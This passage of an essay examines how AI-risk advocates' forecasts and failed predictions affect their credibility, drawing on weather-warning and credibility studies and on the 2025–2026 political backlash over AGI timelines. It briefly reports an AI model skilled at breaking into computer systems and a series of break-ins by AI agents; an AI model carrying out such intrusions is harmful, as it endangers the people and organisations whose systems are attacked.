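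An advocate who recorded a leading bot's probabilities at the start of the year can use them as a baseline for that year's forecasts. Suppose the bot had given her three events 80%, 40% and 10%. Its squared penalties would be 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01, for a Brier score of 0.07. Her 0.18 is better than the 0.25 she would have got by always saying 50%, but she would have done better still by copying the bot. Three forecasts are far too few to prove that the bot is the better forecaster, but she should print its numbers beside hers.

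## How listeners judge a forecaster who misses

Few people who hear about a failed forecast will look up the forecaster's Brier score. If an advocate gives a 70% chance that an AI company will report the theft of a model's code, and none does, most listeners will conclude that she was wrong. Psychologists have measured how much trust forecasters lose this way, mostly using made-up scenarios about volcanoes, stock tips and car accidents. Researchers who study tornado warnings have looked for the same effect in real life.

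### How many misses to expect

An advocate who publishes enough forecasts is almost sure to miss some. If she makes ten independent forecasts, each with an 80% chance of coming true, she will miss two on average, and the chance that she misses at least one is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10).

| Misses among ten forecasts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 11% | 27% | 30% | 20% | 9% | 3% |

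A critic looking for an example of her being wrong will therefore usually find one, even if she is perfectly calibrated.

AI forecasts tend to succeed or fail together, which changes these chances but not the average. In the extreme case, all ten forecasts depend on the same thing, so there is an 80% chance that none fails and a 20% chance that they all do. The average is still two misses, but listeners would see her as either brilliant or a fraud.

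### What false alarms cost

About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they should show whether misses destroy trust. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared areas with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After they allowed for other factors, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas. The estimates vary because Simmons and Sutter measured the rate over different areas and periods. They also credit a fall in the national false-alarm rate with reducing deaths by 4–11%.

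In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and their guesses about the false-alarm rate had no correlation with the actual rate in their county. We would expect a correlation if people ignored warnings because too many had been false. The actual rate also didn't predict whether residents took protective action such as sheltering. Surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take protective action.

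These findings are hard to reconcile. Deaths are a better guide to behavior than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter didn't account for. False alarms may well lead to more deaths, but probably not because residents accurately count them.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied false alarms with a game in which people decide whether to salt icy roads. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results. He analysed the decisions of 354 psychology students, who each managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most students received recommendations from a computer program,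 and LeClerc varied the chance of freezing at which the program recommended salting. Some of these students also saw the probability of freezing. The students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

| Chance of freezing at which the program recommended salt | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights caught, out of 18 | Trust without the probability | Trust with the probability |
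|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 18 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 16 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 7 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust generally rose as false alarms became rarer, but only by about half a point from the top row to the bottom. And the program that warned least often failed to warn of 11 freezing nights. Showing the probability worked better than cutting false alarms. With the 20% threshold, students who saw the probability made better decisions and followed the advice more often. They also reported more trust, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on decisions, trust or how often students followed the advice.

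The students were playing for a few dollars, and even the best program gave false alarms 53% of the time. We can't tell from this how they would treat a forecaster who is wrong one time in five.

In an earlier version of the game, nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed the advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. Explaining how the program worked and that following it would benefit them in the long run didn't help. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a similar game in which an explanation was also a poor substitute for the probability. Flat recommendations to take precautions were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities, but a forecast that combined the two had most of the advantages of both.

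Probabilities can also make people too relaxed about unlikely disasters. In the earlier version, salting was worthwhile at a 17% chance of freezing. When the chance was about 17–23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a predicted temperature. Listeners who are warned of a 20% chance of catastrophe may hear "probably not" and do nothing, so the forecaster should also say what she thinks a 20% chance justifies doing.

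### How confident to sound

Someone who sounds certain can win people's trust but may lose it when they catch her in an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with college students in which an error did more damage to witnesses who had been confident about it. According to *The Psychologist*, participants judging two witnesses to a car accident at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident one more credible.

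MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments, in which participants chose between opposing witnesses. Their choices depended on whether a witness had good reason to be as sure as she was, not on her confidence or accuracy alone. A witness can therefore keep much of her credibility after a mistake if she had said she was unsure about that point.

An advocate can benefit from this only if she is more confident about some forecasts than others. If she gives some 90% and others 55%, and most of her misses are among the 55% forecasts, listeners can see that she knew which ones were shaky. If she is emphatic about all of them, listeners have no reason to trust the rest after the first miss. But if the minister has to choose between advisers before any of their forecasts has come due, she may side with the most confident one. This gives advocates a reason to exaggerate their confidence,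 though those who do will lose credibility when their forecasts miss.

The experiments simplify the advocate's problem. Participants judged strangers on what they said about an invented accident, but many people who hear an AI forecast already have strong opinions about the person who made it.

Forecasters can admit uncertainty without sounding weak. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. However, participants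 disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) also tested *confidence intervals*, ranges that should contain the right answer with a stated probability. In all but one of these studies, people were more inclined to follow an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

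An advocate can therefore be firm about her probability while admitting that the outcome is uncertain. "There's a 70% chance of this, and I'd bet on it at those odds" should work better than "I'm not sure, but it will probably happen", even if she means the same thing by both. But these studies tested whether people like and follow uncertain advice, and people may feel differently about advice that has failed.

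### Words, numbers and ranges after a miss

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, tested how people judge an expert after something "unlikely" happens. In the first of three experiments, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast about whether lava would travel 3.5 km. Each read that this was "unlikely", that it had a "20% likelihood", or both, in either order. They rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5 before and after learning that the lava had gone further.

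The expert lost credibility in every group, but lost the most with "unlikely" and the least with "20% likelihood". Wording explained about 8% of the variation in credibility loss. The expert also lost significantly more credibility with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" makes people think about the event not happening, so they are more surprised when it does. This evidence supports Todd's choice to give AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem instead of calling that outcome unlikely.

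The other two experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used stories about floods and forest fires. Participants judged the expert about equally whether the forecast was "20%", "10–30%" or "15–25%". In the last experiment, all the forecasts were numerical, but participants who were less comfortable with numbers still lowered the expert's rating by an average of 0.62 points after the flood and 1.07 after the fire. People were also willing to pay more for home insurance after these disasters, so an expert who wrongly plays down a danger may lose trust while making listeners more careful.

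This kind of miss, in which a danger called unlikely happens, is mainly a problem for sceptics. People who warn about AI more often call something likely that then doesn't happen. Jenkins and colleagues also tested that case in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* and found that numbers were no better than words.

In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019), Robert Collins and David Mandel found much the same in two experiments, the first with 258 people. Participants imagined following a financial adviser's forecast about whether a stock would rise. When the adviser thought a rise improbable but the stock rose, saying "20%" hurt the adviser's credibility less than saying "unlikely". When the stock didn't rise, the adviser got more credit for saying "unlikely". Choosing between "likely" and "70%" made no difference, whether the forecast was right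 or wrong.

An advocate shouldn't expect a stated probability to protect her credibility when an 80% forecast fails. She should still publish the probability, so that if two in ten such forecasts miss, people can see that this is the rate she told them to expect.

Collins and Mandel also found that people understand words like "unlikely" more clearly as recommendations than as probabilities, while the opposite is true of numbers. They advise experts to state forecasts in numbers and to make recommendations separately, with arguments.

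The flood and fire stories used ranges of probability, but a forecaster can also give a range of outcomes, such as "between $150 billion and $300 billion". In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) tested such ranges with forecasts of sea-level rise. Regardless of their education or political party, readers trusted the scientists more when the forecast included a best and a worst case as well as the most likely figure. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe explains that the benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges would cause further damage nobody could predict.

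People who warn about AI are in an awkward position. They can give a range for next year's AI revenue, but nobody can put reliable limits on what superintelligence would do. Hiding that uncertainty would be dishonest, but an advocate can leave it out of her revenue forecast, where it is irrelevant, and discuss it when she explains why she is worried.

### From tornadoes to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested how people judge someone whose AI forecast has failed. The closest is *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, a survey experiment by political scientists Menon and Zhang (2025), which showed 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the shorter timelines made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government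 safety nets. The researchers suspect that many people found the 2026 forecast hard to believe. If so, a very early date may do little to persuade the public even before it is missed.

The weather studies are an imperfect guide to AI forecasts because weather forecasts are frequent and people soon see how they turn out. The students managing the roads saw 60 results in one session. Someone following an AI forecaster may see three or four results a year, some of them disputed. Each miss might then count for more, because there is little else to judge by, or people might forget the forecast before it comes due.

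Listeners can judge a weather forecaster by many past predictions of freezing temperatures. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts can't have a track record of predicting AGI, so listeners can check an AI forecaster's confidence only against nearer events.

Precautions against bad weather are also a fairly small burden. Sheltering from a tornado might take an hour, and studies that LeClerc reviews suggest that most people who evacuate unnecessarily before a hurricane will evacuate again. Halting AI development would cost companies billions of dollars, and if the danger didn't materialise, they would have a strong reason to remind the public of the false alarm. A government might therefore forgive an advocate whose false alarm led to an audit, but not one whose false alarm led to a halt.

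The biggest difference from the experiments is probably that most people learn about AI forecasts from the press. In the experiments, everyone read the forecaster's exact words and then found out what happened. A newspaper reader may see a forecast without its probability, or hear about the one that failed but not the eight that came true. If people don't know how often tornado warnings in their own county are wrong, they are unlikely to know an AI forecaster's hit rate, so her public reputation may depend on one or two famous forecasts. Readers who examine the whole record can be more forgiving. For example, Collier discussed Kokotajlo's misses with him in detail, and his successes still made her nervous.

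### What to announce beforehand

When an advocate publishes a list of forecasts, she should say how many she expects to get wrong. With ten forecasts at 80%, she might write:

> I give each of these forecasts an 80% chance, so I expect about two to fail. If the forecasts are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fail. Several depend on how fast AI improves, so they may fail together. If five or more fail, I will say publicly that I was overconfident or that I misjudged something they have in common.

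Without the last sentence, she could use the statement to excuse any number of misses. If the forecasts are independent, a calibrated forecaster has only a 3% chance of missing five or more, while someone whose "80%" forecasts come true half the time has a 62% chance. Correlation makes five misses more likely even for a calibrated forecaster, so she shouldn't promise to blame overconfidence alone.

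The students in the road-salting study ignored a similar explanation about long-run results, so this statement probably won't protect her from everyone. But it gives a fair-minded reporter something to quote when the first forecast fails and lets her show that she isn't making up an excuse.

After a miss, a forecaster should briefly explain what went wrong. LeClerc cites research on car warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. But the explanation should never replace acknowledging that the forecast was wrong, since Tetlock's experts also had plenty of explanations for their misses.

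She also has to decide which forecast to lead with. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to AI doing most of an AI company's research by the end of next year, and sceptics give it 3%. That forecast belongs on her list because, as with Event B earlier, success should raise a listener's trust much more than failure lowers it. But by her own estimate it probably won't happen, and if she leads with it and it fails, people who remember only the headline will think she was wrong. *AI 2027* took this risk by putting a year earlier than its authors' medians in the title.

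She would do better to lead with a forecast that she thinks will probably come true and that sceptics doubt. If she most needs people to hear about the 30% danger, she can present it as a warning: "Governments should prepare for AI to do most AI research by the end of next year, because there is a 30% chance that it will." If a newspaper leaves out the number, readers will still see that she is telling governments to prepare, which can be good advice even if the event never happens.

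## When one advocate's miss is charged to everyone

An advocate can word her forecasts carefully, say how many she expects to fail and admit when they do, and still lose the minister's trust because someone else's forecast failed. *Spillover* is the loss of credibility people suffer when listeners group them with someone else whose forecast failed. Because of spillover, a forecast can benefit the person who publishes it and still harm everyone else who shares her cause.

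### How blame spreads

Most listeners can't tell advocates apart. People who follow the field know how much Christiano, Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree, but a minister may know only that there are "doomers". Even well-informed critics group them together. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay about the effective altruism movement, accuses people in and around the movement of pushing back their dates when their forecasts fail. Its examples from 2025 are the *AI 2027* team's later dates and a Metaculus forecast for AGI that slipped from 2030 to 2033, along with Amodei's excuses for his forecast about code. These forecasts came from a small research group, a crowd on a website and a chief executive, none of whom is responsible for the others' forecasts.

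Opponents also get to choose whom to quote. If 20 advocates each publish one independent forecast with an 80% chance of being right, there is a 99% chance that at least one fails, so opponents will nearly always have a miss to quote. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus recalls drafting an essay that centered on a single tweet by the physicist Max Tegmark. He concedes that the tweet may not represent all doomers, but calls it typical of what he has heard from many.

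The boldest forecasts tend to get the most attention. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed predictions of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the study covered 79 predictions going back to 1970. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of theirs, and other people in less than half. By the end of 2020, 48 of the 79 had passed their dates without a catastrophe. Rode and Fischbeck argue that such failures undermine trust in climate science, but they counted search results and didn't measure trust.

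This kind of coverage can make even an accurate group look foolish. Suppose five advocates expect a milestone in 2027, 2029, 2031, 2033 and 2035, and it arrives in 2031. Their average was exactly right. But if newspapers covered only the 2027 forecast, the public will remember the group as four years too early.

Some opponents blame AI advocates for the failures of other movements. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a partisan attack, notes that the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and treats his signature as evidence that the same people are selling a new apocalypse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more thoughtful version of the argument, placing AI last in a series of predicted disasters that includes nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, none of which has destroyed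 civilization. Palladium grants that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning, but many people who use the argument won't.

### What chemical accidents and climate protests suggest

No study seems to have measured spillover among AI forecasters, but economists and management scholars have measured it among companies. The economist Jean Tirole argues that when outsiders can't see clearly how each member of a group behaves, they judge each one partly by what the others have done. One study found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors even lost more on the stock market than the company making the recall.

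The management scholars Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 92 accidents in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000, measuring how the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations moved in the five days after each accident at another firm. Before a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. In the five years after the leak, it cost them about 1.1%, roughly what the firms responsible for accidents lost on average over the whole period.

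The losses to other firms became negligible after 1989, when the industry's trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care. Members opened their plants to visitors, told local officials about the risks and helped one another respond to emergencies. Earlier studies had found that members didn't cut pollution faster than other firms. Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked by giving people information, since an accident shocks people less if they already know how likely accidents are.

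After one notorious failure, people may start to treat every small miss as a sign of something wrong with the whole group, as they did with chemical leaks after Bhopal. Responsible Care protected the chemical industry from the fallout from accidents at member firms, but it gave members no extra protection when accidents happened elsewhere. If the same holds for forecasting, an advocate who tells people in advance how many misses to expect mostly protects her colleagues, and she is still exposed to their misses.

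The comparison is loose, because shareholders also worry about regulation and insurance costs, which can affect a whole industry regardless of its members' reputations. Barnett and King's models also explain only 1–2% of the variation in share prices, although they say this is normal for a single kind of news.

Research on protest is more reassuring. In an experiment described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), people who read about extreme protests thought less of the activists but became more concerned about climate change than people who read about moderate protests. This surprised one of the researchers, because studies of other movements had found that extreme protest also reduced support for the cause. So listeners can sometimes separate a group from its cause, at least when the group's behavior is what offends them.

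A failed forecast is different because it may show that the cause rests on a mistake. If a forecaster expected automated AI research by 2027 based on a trend in time horizons, and the trend breaks, everyone who relied on it should lose some credibility, whether or not they published a date. Outsiders also have some reason to think that advocates influence one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this is a small world in which two of the most prominent voices, Christiano and Cotra, are married to each other. But it is unfair to also blame people who used other arguments or had said publicly that the forecast was too early.

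### Who gains from a bold forecast and who pays

Suppose a correct forecast earns the forecaster 1 unit of credibility, and a miss loses the whole movement 5 units, a tenth of which (0.5) is her own loss. If *p* is the chance that the forecast comes true, she gains on average when *p* is greater than 0.5 × (1 − *p*), or above 33%. The movement as a whole, including her, gains on average only when *p* is greater than 5 × (1 − *p*), or above 83%.

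Between those two figures, publishing helps her and hurts the group. A forecast with a 60% chance of success gains her an average of 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4 units, while the group as a whole loses 1.4. She may publish it in good faith, because she notices the invitations that follow a success but never hears about the meeting a colleague failed to get after a miss.

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about *AI 2027*, whose title he thought sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, at the expense of more cooperative people. He hadn't told the authors beforehand because he didn't expect it to make any difference. Kokotajlo replied that they had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the title mattered, arguing that nobody will hold it against the authors if AI has obviously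 stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped them if it hasn't.

The arithmetic so far assumes that only the forecaster benefits from a hit. In fact, successes spill over too. Barnett and King note that one firm's success can make a young industry look legitimate and so help its rivals to raise money. When Collier conceded that "bullish futurists" had the better record on AI, she was crediting a whole group, some of whose members had published very little. If a hit is worth more to the movement than to the forecaster, the group's break-even point falls:

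| Total value of a hit to the movement, including the forecaster's 1 | Chance of success above which the group gains | Chance above which the forecaster gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 33% |
| 2 | 71% | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 20% | 33% |

If a hit is worth 10 units in total, the forecaster's interests match the movement's. If it is worth 20, she is too cautious, because a forecast with a 25% chance of success would help the movement but hurt her. Advocates could therefore be publishing too few bold forecasts.

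Nobody knows these values, and they surely differ between forecasts. A surprising success in a field that ministers care about, such as cybersecurity, might help everyone a great deal, while one more correct guess about a test score will mostly help whoever made it. A failed date for superintelligence probably harms other people the most, because opponents can explain it in one sentence. An advocate should be most careful with such forecasts and consult a few colleagues who would share the blame before publishing one.

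### The fear of a quiet 2028

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, worried that the campaign to raise the alarm might have been "too successful too soon". Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies had just signed statements about extinction, and politicians were staking their reputations on the issue, but he thought AI that could threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away. He imagined people looking back in 2028, having seen the benefits of AI and some of the ordinary harms but nothing close to a catastrophe, and finding the fuss of 2023 silly. He compared this to what happened to *The Limits to Growth*, a famous 1972 warning about the exhaustion of the planet's resources. In his scenario, the world is just entering its most dangerous period in 2028, when leaders who feel they were fooled once are harder to persuade.

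One reader replied that even if transformative AI took 20 or 30 years, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 and people would expect more to come. The reader thought they would hardly accuse anyone of crying wolf about a technology that kept growing in importance. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader argued that even if research stalled, existing AI would keep changing schools and offices for years, so the public wouldn't dismiss it as it had dismissed nanotechnology. And if an economic crisis stopped the spread of AI, people would blame the crisis rather than the forecasters.

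The best objection to these replies is that impressive AI may look harmless. People who use a helpful product every day and see no disaster may conclude that the pessimists nearly deprived them of something wonderful. The critic who raised this also doubted that visible harms would help much, because anger about lost jobs or misinformation could lead to limits on how companies use AI while research into more dangerous systems continued. Others answered that harms such as a chatbot's apparent role in a suicide would keep people uneasy, and that serious people would keep joining the debate.

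Three years later, the optimists have mostly been right so far. AI has improved faster than nearly all forecasters expected, and few people would call it a fad. But a backlash can start more easily than Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics thought. It took only one disappointing product launch in 2025, not a quiet decade, for senior officials to declare the warnings false.

### Did advocates cry wolf?

The accusation was common well before that launch. On a panel in late 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and the world did not end. The investor Sarah Guo, on the same panel, said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

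One defender of the advocates took both claims literally and looked for evidence. Doctors in the nineteenth century did worry that train travel caused madness, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead wires that electrocuted people, but the defender found nobody credible who thought that trains or electricity would destroy humanity. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists almost unanimously reassured them. With AI, many leading experts are themselves worried. The year-2000 computer bug caused little trouble partly because programmers had spent years fixing it. That last example both helps and hurts forecasters, since a warning that people act on looks the same afterwards as a false alarm.

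The same writer asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. Critics often offered something else:

- OpenAI's decision to delay the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, which was about misuse such as misinformation
- Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years, which nobody can call false until 2043
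- proposals to regulate models above a certain size

The writer did criticize some of these proposals. The research group The Future Society had suggested strict rules for models trained with at least 10^23 arithmetic operations, but companies had already released models above that threshold without disaster. Someone can reasonably want precautions against an unlikely danger, so a proposal like this isn't a prediction. But a listener who hears that a model needs emergency rules, and then uses it to write emails, will feel that the warning was a false alarm.

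This rebuttal is convincing about predictions of catastrophe by a specific date, although the search was modest. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the tweet, many of them sympathetic to the writer, and one commenter pointed to a popular account that exaggerates research findings. The rebuttal doesn't address complaints about failed capability forecasts, of which Amodei's is a clear example. The writer also agreed that it would be fair to say advocates had cried wolf if no AI capable of taking power from humanity appeared within ten years.

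Another commenter, who put the chance of doom at about 90%, said he would accept the damage to his reputation if the world survived. That is brave, but if he is wrong, people will also hold it against advocates who said 5%.

### From Sacks to Mythos

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards AGI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, announced that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) lists his four reasons. He argued that the leading companies' models were close in capability, so no single AI was pulling ahead, and that freely available models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He also said that start-ups were building specialised products on top of general models, so one superintelligence would not capture all the value, and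 that models still needed people to prompt them, check their work and set their goals.

These were reasonable observations about the summer of 2025, but each counted against different people, and Sacks could announce a general refutation only by treating them as if they all held the same view. The close race was a fair point against *AI 2027*, which gave its leading company a much longer lead than any real one had, but it fitted the gradual progress that Christiano had predicted. Cheap open models counted against Aschenbrenner, who had expected them to fade, but they would alarm anyone worried about terrorists using AI. The need for human oversight contradicted almost nobody, since even *AI 2027* put the drastic changes two years later.

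Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". When Kokotajlo gave later dates for AGI, Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was furious at having been misled. Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", and complained that the country had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a fantasy.

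Marcus had criticised the scenario when it came out, so he wasn't relying on hindsight. But a later median forecast doesn't refute a scenario whose main events are still in the future. In early 2026 Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving during that term. Marcus, by contrast, stated his forecast without any uncertainty. If AGI arrives before January 2029, opponents will be able to quote him against other sceptics, as he quoted *AI 2027*.

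In December the advocates responded in interviews for MIT Technology Review, which Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces. The journalist spoke to 20 people who study or campaign on AI safety. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly in the past year, and one thanked God for the extra time, but they were no less committed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said even AGI within 30 years would be a huge deal. Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

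Russell and Toner were right that a danger 20 years away can justify work today. But they were speaking for a movement whose best-known publication has a year in its title, so a suspicious listener could take this for a retreat. They would have been more persuasive if everyone had heard them say this in April, when *AI 2027* was making headlines.

The politics changed again within months. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how officials who had mocked AI safety in early 2025 were, by the spring of 2026, discussing a formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to theirs. The reason was Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use it. (The columnist discloses that his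 fiancé works at Anthropic.)

By September some of the press had turned on the sceptics. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* cites that summer's series of break-ins by AI agents as evidence and quotes Cotra and Mowshowitz, among others, as authorities. But Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists believe both "boosters" and "doomers" too readily, and suggests that the two differ less than one might think, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power.

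The accusations of 2025 didn't stop the same administration from acting on a danger less than a year later, or stop journalists from consulting the people who had warned of it. This is good evidence that a backlash needn't last after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do. It is much weaker evidence about whether failed forecasts do harm. Officials changed their minds because of Mythos, and we can't tell whether they would have acted sooner if they had trusted the advocates more. Sacks had also recently left his job as AI adviser, which may have contributed to the change.

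The order of events also doesn't suggest that a missed forecast caused the hostility. Trump revoked the previous government's rules on safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in February. *AI 2027* came out in April. Officials who already opposed regulation may have found the later dates a convenient argument, but they would probably have found another without them.

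The case that worried Ó hÉigeartaigh also remains untested, because this quiet spell lasted only from about August to April. If several years had passed without a model like Mythos, the officials who felt misled might have let their irritation shape the law.

According to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo said in the autumn of 2026 that the intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration as AI improves itself) seems likely to happen in 2027 "after all". Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones notes that this second view is an outlier even among people who fear AI, but people overlook that difference when they blame every advocate for one advocate's miss. Because "reasonable chance" gives no number, nobody will be able to score Christiano's warning if nothing terrible has happened by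 the following May, and opponents will be free to call it a failed prophecy.

### Four ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to keep the claim about risk separate from any date, as Russell and Toner did. An advocate can write, on the same page as her forecast: "If this date turns out to be five years too early, I'll have been wrong about the speed of progress, but I'll still think nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people." In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly asked advocates to say plainly that they didn't know when dangerous AI would arrive. Such a statement has little downside and is fair to listeners, provided she makes it before the miss.

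It has limits, though. Some campaigners believe politicians won't act urgently on a warning full of uncertainty, and an advocate who never gives a date can't build a track record. Yudkowsky has mostly refused to forecast when AGI will arrive, but this hasn't protected him, because critics infer dates from his bet with Caplan and from stray remarks, and argue about what he meant.

Forecasters may do better to disagree in public. If one advocate gives a milestone a 70% chance and another gives it 20%, one of them will have made the better forecast whatever happens, and opponents will find it harder to say that "the doomers" were wrong. Rode and Fischbeck similarly argue that climate scientists' wish to appear unanimous may make the danger seem more serious but weaken their credibility. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate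 activists gained public support when they actively distanced themselves from radicals. The result concerns tactics such as vandalism, so it may not apply to forecasts.

Disagreement helps only if people can see it before the outcome. Lifland's median for AGI was three years later than Kokotajlo's when *AI 2027* came out, but both put their names to the same scenario, and most readers remember only one year from it. If Lifland had published a short dissent with his own dates on the same day, reporters could have quoted it. Advocates may be reluctant to dissent publicly from friends, and opponents will say that the experts can't agree, but that is a smaller problem than being wrong together.

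Forecasts signed by individuals also limit the damage by making it clearer who was wrong. Suppose signatures reduce the total harm from a miss from 5 units to 2, and the forecaster now bears half of it. If a hit is still worth 1, she gains when the chance of success is above 50% and the group gains when it is above 67%, so the range in which their interests conflict shrinks from 50 percentage points to 17. When Anthropic wrote "we expect" powerful AI by early 2027, it committed thousands of employees to a date that many of them may doubt.

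But an individual's forecast can still be associated with their employer. Mother Jones noted that Christiano was speaking in a personal capacity, but it also identified him as a member of OpenAI's board. Organisations also have a duty to report what they know. If a company's internal data suggest that its next model will be dangerous, the minister needs to hear that from the company, even if the company might be wrong.

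Campaign groups can avoid the problem by giving no dates and leaving forecasts to forecasters. The extinction statement that McKibben signed did this, saying only that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The Dossier attacked it anyway, but had to take its examples of failed dates from the climate movement. Most campaigns can make their case without a date, because audits and whistleblower protections would be useful whether dangerous AI is two or fifteen years away. A demand for an immediate halt is harder to separate from a forecast, since people will ask why it has to happen now.

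A group that avoids predicting dates should also be careful where it sets the thresholds for rules it proposes. If a rule covers models that millions of people already use safely, listeners will think the group is predicting disaster, even if it isn't. The group can explain that the rule is a precaution and say what safety test result would make it unnecessary.

It is probably best for most advocates if a few named forecasters publish dates, disagree openly and keep their own records, while campaign groups argue from the whole range of those forecasts. If a minister asks a campaigner when the danger will arrive, he can tell her that one forecaster with a good record says 2028 and another says 2035, and that the law he wants would help in either case. If the danger hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he won't have a failed prediction of his own to defend.

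## When a forecast of capability advertises progress

Suppose the forecaster who says 2028 gets the earlier milestones right. The minister begins to trust her, as she intended when she published them. But investors and generals can read the same record, and if it persuades them to spend more on AI, she will have helped cause what she fears. Kokotajlo worries about this, and several critics say it has already happened.

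### How a warning can speed things up

A fund manager who reads that AI will soon do most programming may put money into an AI company before her competitors do. A student who reads that superintelligence is near may decide to help build it, or may join an AI company to work on safety and end up improving the company's products. A government may conclude that it is in a race it must not lose.

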